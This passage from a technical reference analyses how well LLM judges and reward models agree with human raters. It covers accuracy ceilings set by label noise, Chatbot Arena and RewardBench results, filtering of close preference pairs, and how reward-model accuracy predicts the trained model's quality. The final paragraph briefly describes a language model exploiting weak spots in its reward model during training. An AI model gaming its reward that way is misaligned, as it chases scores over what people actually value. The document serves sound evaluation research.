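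*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, June 2026) separates these possibilities by comparing judges with judges, judges with people, and people with people on the same answers. Three people and five language models scored each of 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and daily life in eight Indian languages. The models, released between 2023 and 2025, were GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4 and Mistral Large 3. The table gives average correlations between two raters' scores.

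| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer meets checkable requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Whether the answer contains made-up content | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |

On the checkable criterion, the AI judges agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with one another. On the other two criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. Measuring only the agreement between judges would have made them seem as reliable as human raters on all three.

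The researchers call the last two criteria subjective. That label fits language better than made-up content, which is partly a matter of fact. The AI judges may have known less about local facts than the people did, so the result may reflect missing knowledge rather than different standards.

We can roughly estimate how much of the judges' agreement comes from a standard they share with people if we assume that all the people share one standard and add their own noise (calculated for this reference). That standard would explain about 70% of the correlation between judges on the checkable criterion, about 45% on made-up content and 34% on language. The rest must come from something the judges share with one another but not with the people. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest overlapping training text and similar training methods as likely sources.

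A fair comparison measures judges and people against the same standard. When the researchers compared the judges with the average of three people's scores instead of one person's, the correlation on the checkable criterion rose from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between two people. An average, like a majority label, is easier to match than a single rating. A study that compares judges with averages but people with other individuals can therefore make the judges look better than people when they aren't.

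These figures are for scores of single answers, but the researchers also had 14 models choose between answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Over 2,430 pairs, kappa was 0.445 between the judges and 0.128 between the judges and people. The dataset merges the human labels for each pair into one, so agreement between people can't be calculated. People may have disagreed a lot on these pairs too, and the low kappa between judges and people may partly reflect noisy labels.

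Adding more judges helps only so much, because averaging their scores doesn't remove the errors they share. Assuming again that people share one standard, the average of an unlimited number of these judges would have a correlation of about 0.58 with that standard on language, compared with 0.60 for a single person's scores (calculated for this reference). On the checkable criterion, the judges' average would reach 0.83, compared with 0.69 for one person. A panel of AI judges could therefore replace several labelers on the checkable criterion, but on language it would add only about as much information as one more person.

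## Reward-model accuracy set against the ceiling

The human agreement rate is the lowest value the ceiling on reward-model accuracy can take, though many researchers treat it as the ceiling itself. The ceiling can be up to 12.5 percentage points higher, with the largest difference at 62.5% agreement (calculated for this reference). Even so, many published accuracies are close to or below the agreement rate, which could be due to noisy labels or weak reward models.

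### Accuracy and agreement on the same labels

Few projects publish both reward-model accuracy and the agreement rate for the same labelers. OpenAI did in 2022 for InstructGPT, whose labelers ranked four to nine responses at once. The researchers split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups' labels, leaving out a different group each time. The reward models matched 72.4% (± 0.4) of the choices made by labelers whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6% (± 0.9) of the choices made by the group left out.

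| Labels to predict | Two people agree | Possible ceiling | Reward-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, labelers the model trained on | 72.6% | 73–84% | 72.4% |
| InstructGPT, other labelers | 72.6% | 73–84% | 69.6% |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022 | 63% (researcher and crowdworker) | 63–75.5% | 67–74% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | Not reported | At least 69%, or 80% if the best 2025 score holds | 66.6% in 2024, up to 79.8% in 2025 |
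| Chatbot Arena votes on similar responses | Not reported | At least 68% | 65.8% in 2024 |

Each pair in the Chatbot Arena set has only one vote, so nobody can calculate how often its voters agree. The ceiling in those rows is the highest accuracy any reward model or AI judge has reached, because the true ceiling can't be lower.

The near match between InstructGPT's 72.4% reward-model accuracy and its labelers' 72.6% agreement is probably a coincidence, not evidence that agreement caps accuracy. If the quality gaps follow a bell curve, the accuracy ceiling for these labels is about 80%. A reward model with 72.4% accuracy would then score the response that most people like less above the other in about one pair in five (calculated for this reference). The reward models had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI's researchers found that training one with 175 billion could be unstable, so limited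 capacity may explain part of the shortfall.

Anthropic's researchers tested their reward model on three groups of pairs, and its accuracy on each was higher than the 63% agreement rate. But that rate may come from an unusually hard sample, on which the reward model's accuracy may have been little higher than 63%.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people's choices more often than people agreed with each other. A reward model could do the same.

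### Predicting votes on Chatbot Arena

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the largest public test of reward models against people's votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They used 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users voted between answers from 20 of the strongest models of the time, and left out ties when calculating accuracy. They chose models that had already been through preference training because they expected those models' responses to be harder to judge.

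Thirteen reward models scored between 57% and 67%. The best, Athene-RM-70B, scored 66.6%. A group of AI judges voting together reached 68.6%. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which appears simply to prefer the longer response, scored 59.8%, higher than five of the thirteen reward models.

Even the best reward model, Athene, was right on only 56% of the pairs where the shorter response had won, compared with about 75% of the rest (the second figure was calculated for this reference). Some of its accuracy therefore probably comes from voters' general preference for longer responses.

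With about 16,000 votes, the standard error of the measured accuracy is around 0.4 points, so a 2-point difference between two reward models is probably real. Frick and colleagues say that a sample this large reduces the noise in individual labels, but a larger sample doesn't raise the ceiling, because a perfect predictor still has to guess one person's vote on every pair.

A year later, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reported much higher scores on the same votes. The team trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had checked. The smallest reached 65.3%, about a point below Athene, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. The best two reached 77.3% and 79.8%.

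The two top scores call for some caution. Both models started from Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. A model of the same size that started from Alibaba's Qwen3 and trained on the same 26 million pairs as the 77.3% model scored only 70.6%. The training pairs came from more than 40 public sources, and the test pairs are also public, so any overlap would inflate the scores. But overlap should also have helped the Qwen3 model, so it can't easily explain why that model scored lower.

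Other evidence suggests that reward models can reach accuracy in the mid-70s on votes like these. In the 2026 *DualEval* test, a proprietary reward model matched arena votes on about 75% of 891 pairs across four domains, and a public one matched 62% (combined figures calculated for this reference). These results can't confirm the 79.8% figure because they come from different pairs.

Reward-model accuracy also sets a minimum for how often voters agree. If the 79.8% accuracy figure is right, two voters must agree on at least 68% of these pairs. An accuracy of 70.6% gives a minimum of 58% (calculated for this reference). Both minimums are consistent with the usual agreement rate of 60 to 75%. If voters agree on 70% of pairs, the accuracy ceiling is between 70% and 82%, or about 78% if the quality gaps follow a bell curve. The best 2024 reward models would then be below the agreement rate, while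 the best 2025 models would be above it, with little room left to improve. If voters agree on 75% of pairs, the ceiling could be as high as 85%.

### Why benchmark scores can be above 90%

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, has 2,985 prompts, each with one response that should win and one that should lose. Some pairs contain a correct program and one with a bug, and others contain a refusal and a response that complies with a dangerous request. The preference labels were checked by hand. By late 2024 several reward models scored above 90%, far above any reported rate of agreement between people on ordinary preference pairs.

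The ceiling depends on the pairs. When one program works and the other doesn't, a careful person would nearly always pick the working one, so the ceiling is close to 100%. On Arena pairs, many people could reasonably prefer either response, so the ceiling is lower. The table gives Liu and colleagues' scores for the same models on both kinds of test. The last column gives the scores for picking the correct answer from pairs where a program or an answer key had determined which one was correct.

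| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Arena votes | Checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0% | 64.8% | 59.2% | 64.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 76.5% | 64.2% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o, as an AI judge | 86.7% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 8B | 93.7% | 78.2% | 70.6% | 75.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1, 8B | 96.4% | 84.1% | 77.3% | 83.4% |
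| Same, with 40 million pairs | 97.8% | 86.5% | 79.8% | 87.2% |

Label noise pulls all scores towards 50%, but it shouldn't change which of two models does better on a large test. In the table, GPT-4o is 8 points behind INF-ORM on RewardBench but 3.5 points ahead on Arena votes, so the two tests must measure somewhat different abilities.

Scores on RewardBench 2, a harder successor, are lower even though its pairs also have clear answers. One reason is that a model must rank the best response above several others. A model that picks the right response over one wrong response 92% of the time would pick it over three wrong ones only 78% of the time if its mistakes were unrelated (calculated for this reference). The hardest category is about following precise instructions. Liu and colleagues report that every earlier reward model scored below 50% there, while their best model reached 67.8%.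 These errors come from the models and would remain even if the labels were perfect.

Frick and colleagues' second dataset shows the same thing more directly because its answers can be checked. They asked small language models questions in math, coding and other subjects, sampled 32 responses to each, and paired right answers with wrong ones. The best reward model in 2024 picked the right answer 69% of the time, and the best in 2025 did so 87% of the time. Since the ceiling is close to 100%, nearly all the remaining errors come from the reward models.

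### How similar responses lower the ceiling

As the two systems being compared become more alike, their responses are usually closer in quality, so even a perfect predictor is right less often. If the quality gaps follow a bell curve and their standard deviation falls from 2 to 1, the ceiling on accuracy falls from 78% to 67.5%.

When quality gaps shrink, a real reward model loses more accuracy than the ceiling does, because its own errors don't shrink with them. If its estimates of the gap had random errors with a standard deviation of 1.7, its accuracy would fall by 12 points, from about 70% to 58%, while the ceiling would fall by 10 (calculated for this reference). A reward model can therefore lose accuracy on newer responses even if it's as good a judge as before. This would help explain why the accuracy of Anthropic's reward model fell from 74% to 67% as the responses improved.

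The Arena data shows little of this effect. On the subset that Frick and colleagues label "similar response", Athene's accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 66.6% overall, and the judges' was 68.2%, compared with 68.6%. The paper doesn't define "similar", and two responses may be similar in wording even though one has a mistake that decides the vote. All 20 models were also strong, so the full set may have almost as high a share of close pairs as the subset. Prompt difficulty made little difference either. Athene scored 66.4% on hard prompts and 66.9% on easy ones, which makes sense because a hard question can still produce one good answer and one bad one.

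Similar responses lower the ceiling only when the label is someone's opinion. In the checkable dataset, all 32 responses to a question came from the same model and probably looked alike, but each pair still had one right answer and one wrong one.

### What raises the ceiling

Most label noise disappears when answers can be checked. Math prompts on Chatbot Arena may show a weaker version of this effect, since users can often tell which answer is right. The AI judges matched 73.6% of votes on math prompts, 5 points more than on all prompts. For Athene the difference was only 2 points.

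Testing against majority labels also raises the ceiling, from 83% to 92% in the earlier example of equally noisy pairs, but not on pairs where people are evenly split.

Knowing who the labeler is helps a reward model when people have stable but different tastes. InstructGPT's reward models were 2.8 points more accurate at predicting the preferences of labelers they had trained on than those of labelers from another group, which suggests that this matters. The difference is nearly three times its standard error if the published margins are standard errors (calculated for this reference). The models didn't know who had produced each label, so they could probably gain more than 2.8 points from that information. But some of the difference could come from the groups having seen different prompts.

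### Whether noisy training labels also lower accuracy

Noise in the test labels limits the accuracy that researchers can measure, but more data can partly make up for noise in the training labels. Suppose each label independently names the better response 72% of the time. The majority of seven such labels is right about 90% of the time (calculated for this reference), so a developer could use seven of them to replace one label with 90% accuracy. A reward model can also average out label errors by learning from many pairs of the same kind, even if each pair has only one label.

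Collecting more labels compensates for labelers' errors only if those errors are random. If labelers consistently prefer longer responses, more labels will strengthen that preference in the model.

Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that many errors in public datasets are systematic. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve their reward model, though random errors should have averaged out over that many pairs. Adding checked pairs kept raising its scores. The scores rose further when they also trained on pairs that had failed their checks, with the winning and losing responses swapped. Swapping them would have made no difference if the original labels had been random. One possible explanation is that language models, not people, had labeled much of the public data.

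Another of their experiments compared ways for people to check the labels. The average score over several benchmarks started at 71.0.

| What the people checking the labels had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No checking | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a list of the qualities a good response should have | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a detailed procedure | 74.2 |

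People working in the usual way, from the responses alone, improved the data by only 0.4 points. Most of the gain came when they could also look up facts and run code. Because the benchmarks consist largely of pairs with a definite right answer, this is good evidence that factual mistakes in the labels do harm, but weaker evidence about pairs on which people differ in taste.

Differences between whole datasets point the same way but are harder to interpret. HelpSteer2-Preference, by Wang and colleagues, cites earlier results for reward models built on Llama 3 70B. Models trained on Anthropic's data or either of two other public datasets scored no more than 60% on RewardBench's hardest chat pairs, while one trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. HelpSteer2 differs from the older datasets in its prompts and responses as well as the reliability of its labels, so the gap of more than 20 points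 can't all be attributed to label noise.

### Experiments with filtering

If close pairs have the noisiest labels, leaving them out of training might produce a better reward model. Gooding and Mansoor tested this with the OpenAI Reddit summaries, using only pairs that more than one person had judged. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture of agreement levels, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested each model on 1,267 other pairs.

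The mixed set produced the most accurate reward model and the low-agreement set clearly the worst. The researchers also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. At the same point in training, the low-agreement model's scores had practically no correlation with coherence ratings (−0.04), compared with 0.53 for the mixed model. The high-agreement model had the strongest correlation with factual consistency (0.72), but the mixed model did better on coherence and relevance. A model trained on pairs that everyone agrees on may learn to recognize obvious errors but not learn much about finer qualities.

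The advantage of the mixed set over the random one is harder to explain, because a random sample should also contain a range of agreement levels. The difference could be due to chance variation between training runs. The poor result for the low-agreement set is more convincing, and it is unsurprising because a label on an evenly split pair is close to a coin toss.

Stiennon and colleagues found that including labels from unsure labelers was better than leaving them out. Five years later, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) published a result at the AAAI conference that appears to contradict this. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, they argue for training on pairs with wide, similar margins. They trained an initial reward model on Anthropic's data, calculated every pair's margin and removed the pairs with the narrowest margins.

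If 60% of people prefer response A, the ideal training penalty would count A as the winner 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. With one label, the whole weight goes to a single response. Lin and colleagues show that the average squared difference between the single-label penalty and the ideal one is smaller when choice probabilities are high and vary little. Collecting enough labels to estimate these probabilities directly would be expensive, because it takes 97 labels on an evenly split pair to get within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

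The weakness of this argument is that errors on individual pairs go in both directions. If labelers choose independently, the penalty from one label is correct on average, and the error in the average penalty shrinks as the number of pairs grows. Removing close pairs reduces this error, but it also leaves less data and changes the mix of pairs the model learns from.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether the margin identifies reliable labels. GPT-4 judged 512 pairs twelve times each. In the fifth of pairs with the widest margins, it gave the same verdict all twelve times on more than half the pairs and matched the original label 83% of the time. In the fifth with the narrowest margins, its verdicts were all the same on fewer than 40% of pairs, and it matched the original label less than half the time.

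The main claim about the reward models is that filtering improves "calibrated accuracy", the Bradley–Terry probability calculated from the model's own margins. This measure can rise without the model matching people's labels more often. Doubling all of a model's margins, for example, would usually raise its calibrated accuracy without changing which response it scores higher in any pair. Training on pairs with wide gaps is likely to widen the margins, so part of the gain may be greater confidence. The language models trained with the filtered reward models also did better, but GPT-4 judged them, and it tends to agree with wide-margin preferences.

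Llama 3's developers also discarded pairs with similar responses at one stage of training. Wang and colleagues removed close pairs too, and their reward model reached 94.1% on RewardBench, but that score alone doesn't show that the removal helped.

### Why the filtering results differ

Part of the explanation may be how much information the removed labels contained. On the Reddit summaries, most disagreement seems to come from pairs where most people prefer the same response, so even an unsure labeler is right more often than not. On the closest pairs in Anthropic's data, the labels matched GPT-4 less than half the time. If GPT-4 is roughly right about those pairs, removing them loses almost no information.

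The filters also removed different kinds of pairs. When a labeler is unsure, the two responses may be close in quality. A narrow reward-model margin can mean that too, or it can mean the model hasn't learned to recognize what people value, in which case the filter discards the pairs the model could learn most from. Because Lin and colleagues ignore the direction of the margin, their filter keeps pairs on which the model strongly disagrees with the label. On such pairs in Anthropic's data, GPT-4 usually sided with the reward models against the human labeler.

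The results also depend on the test set. Gooding and Mansoor tested on a random sample, which includes close pairs, so a model needed some training on close pairs to do well. RewardBench consists of clear-cut pairs, and a model trained without close pairs might do better there even if it became worse at judging close ones. Such a model has also had no chance to learn when its margin should be small.

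Finally, near-ties may do more harm when developers use preference pairs to train a language model directly than when they use them to train a reward model. A reward model only has to learn to score two equally good responses about equally, but DPO pushes the language model away from one of them for no reason. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that near-tied pairs made translation and summarization worse.

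Developers can weight a pair by how strongly labelers preferred one response, instead of just keeping or deleting it. Wang and colleagues multiplied the training penalty by preference strength, so a pair rated "much better" counted three times as much as one rated "slightly better". This raised the RewardBench score from 91.5% to 92.7%, while requiring wider margins on strong preferences left it at 91.5%. They haven't shown whether this weighting helps on close pairs.

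### What accuracy predicts about the trained language model

Developers use reward models to train language models, so it matters whether a few more points of accuracy lead to better responses. Frick and colleagues tested this with nine reward models. They sampled 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model selected one as the best. For each reward model, they paired each selected response with another of the 16 and used DPO to train a copy of the language model on the pairs. They then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024, comparing them with one another and with three unmodified Llama models.

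| Reward model | Accuracy on Arena votes | Arena score of the trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
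| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

The starting model had an Arena score of 1178. Training with the best reward model added 38 points, enough for the trained model to win about 55% of comparisons with the original (calculated for this reference). Four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement. Nemotron-4 had by far the most parameters and the lowest Arena score.

Accuracy predicted the Arena scores better than the other measures that Frick and colleagues calculated from people's votes. The correlation in the table is about 0.71, but with only nine reward models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 (calculated for this reference). OffsetBias is a clear exception, because its language model came fourth even though its accuracy was lower than that of the baseline that seems to pick the longer response. It was the most accurate of the reward models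 and AI judges at picking correct code, which may have made up for its weakness at predicting votes.

The researchers could predict almost nothing about the outcome from a reward model's ability to rank whole systems. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B put the 20 Arena systems in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.95, although it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs. In training, a reward model has to choose between responses from the same language model, so being able to rank systems by average quality does not help.

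RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results. All nine reward models were popular and did well on the benchmark, so their scores differed little, and the differences may have reflected how well each model suited RewardBench's particular pairs.

The connection between accuracy and the live results partly reflects the tastes of Arena users, who supplied the votes for both. If they like long, heavily formatted answers, a reward model that scores such answers highly will predict their votes and train a language model to win them. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the live results for length and formatting, the correlation with accuracy on votes fell slightly, while the correlation with accuracy on checkable answers didn't change.

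The correlation with the live results rose to 0.80 when the researchers scored each reward model mainly on the prompt categories where it did worst, instead of on its average. They suggest that a language model can exploit any area where the reward model judges badly. DPO gives it little opportunity to do so, because the training pairs are fixed in advance. Reinforcement learning keeps producing new responses to score, so a weakness that did little harm in this test could do more there.
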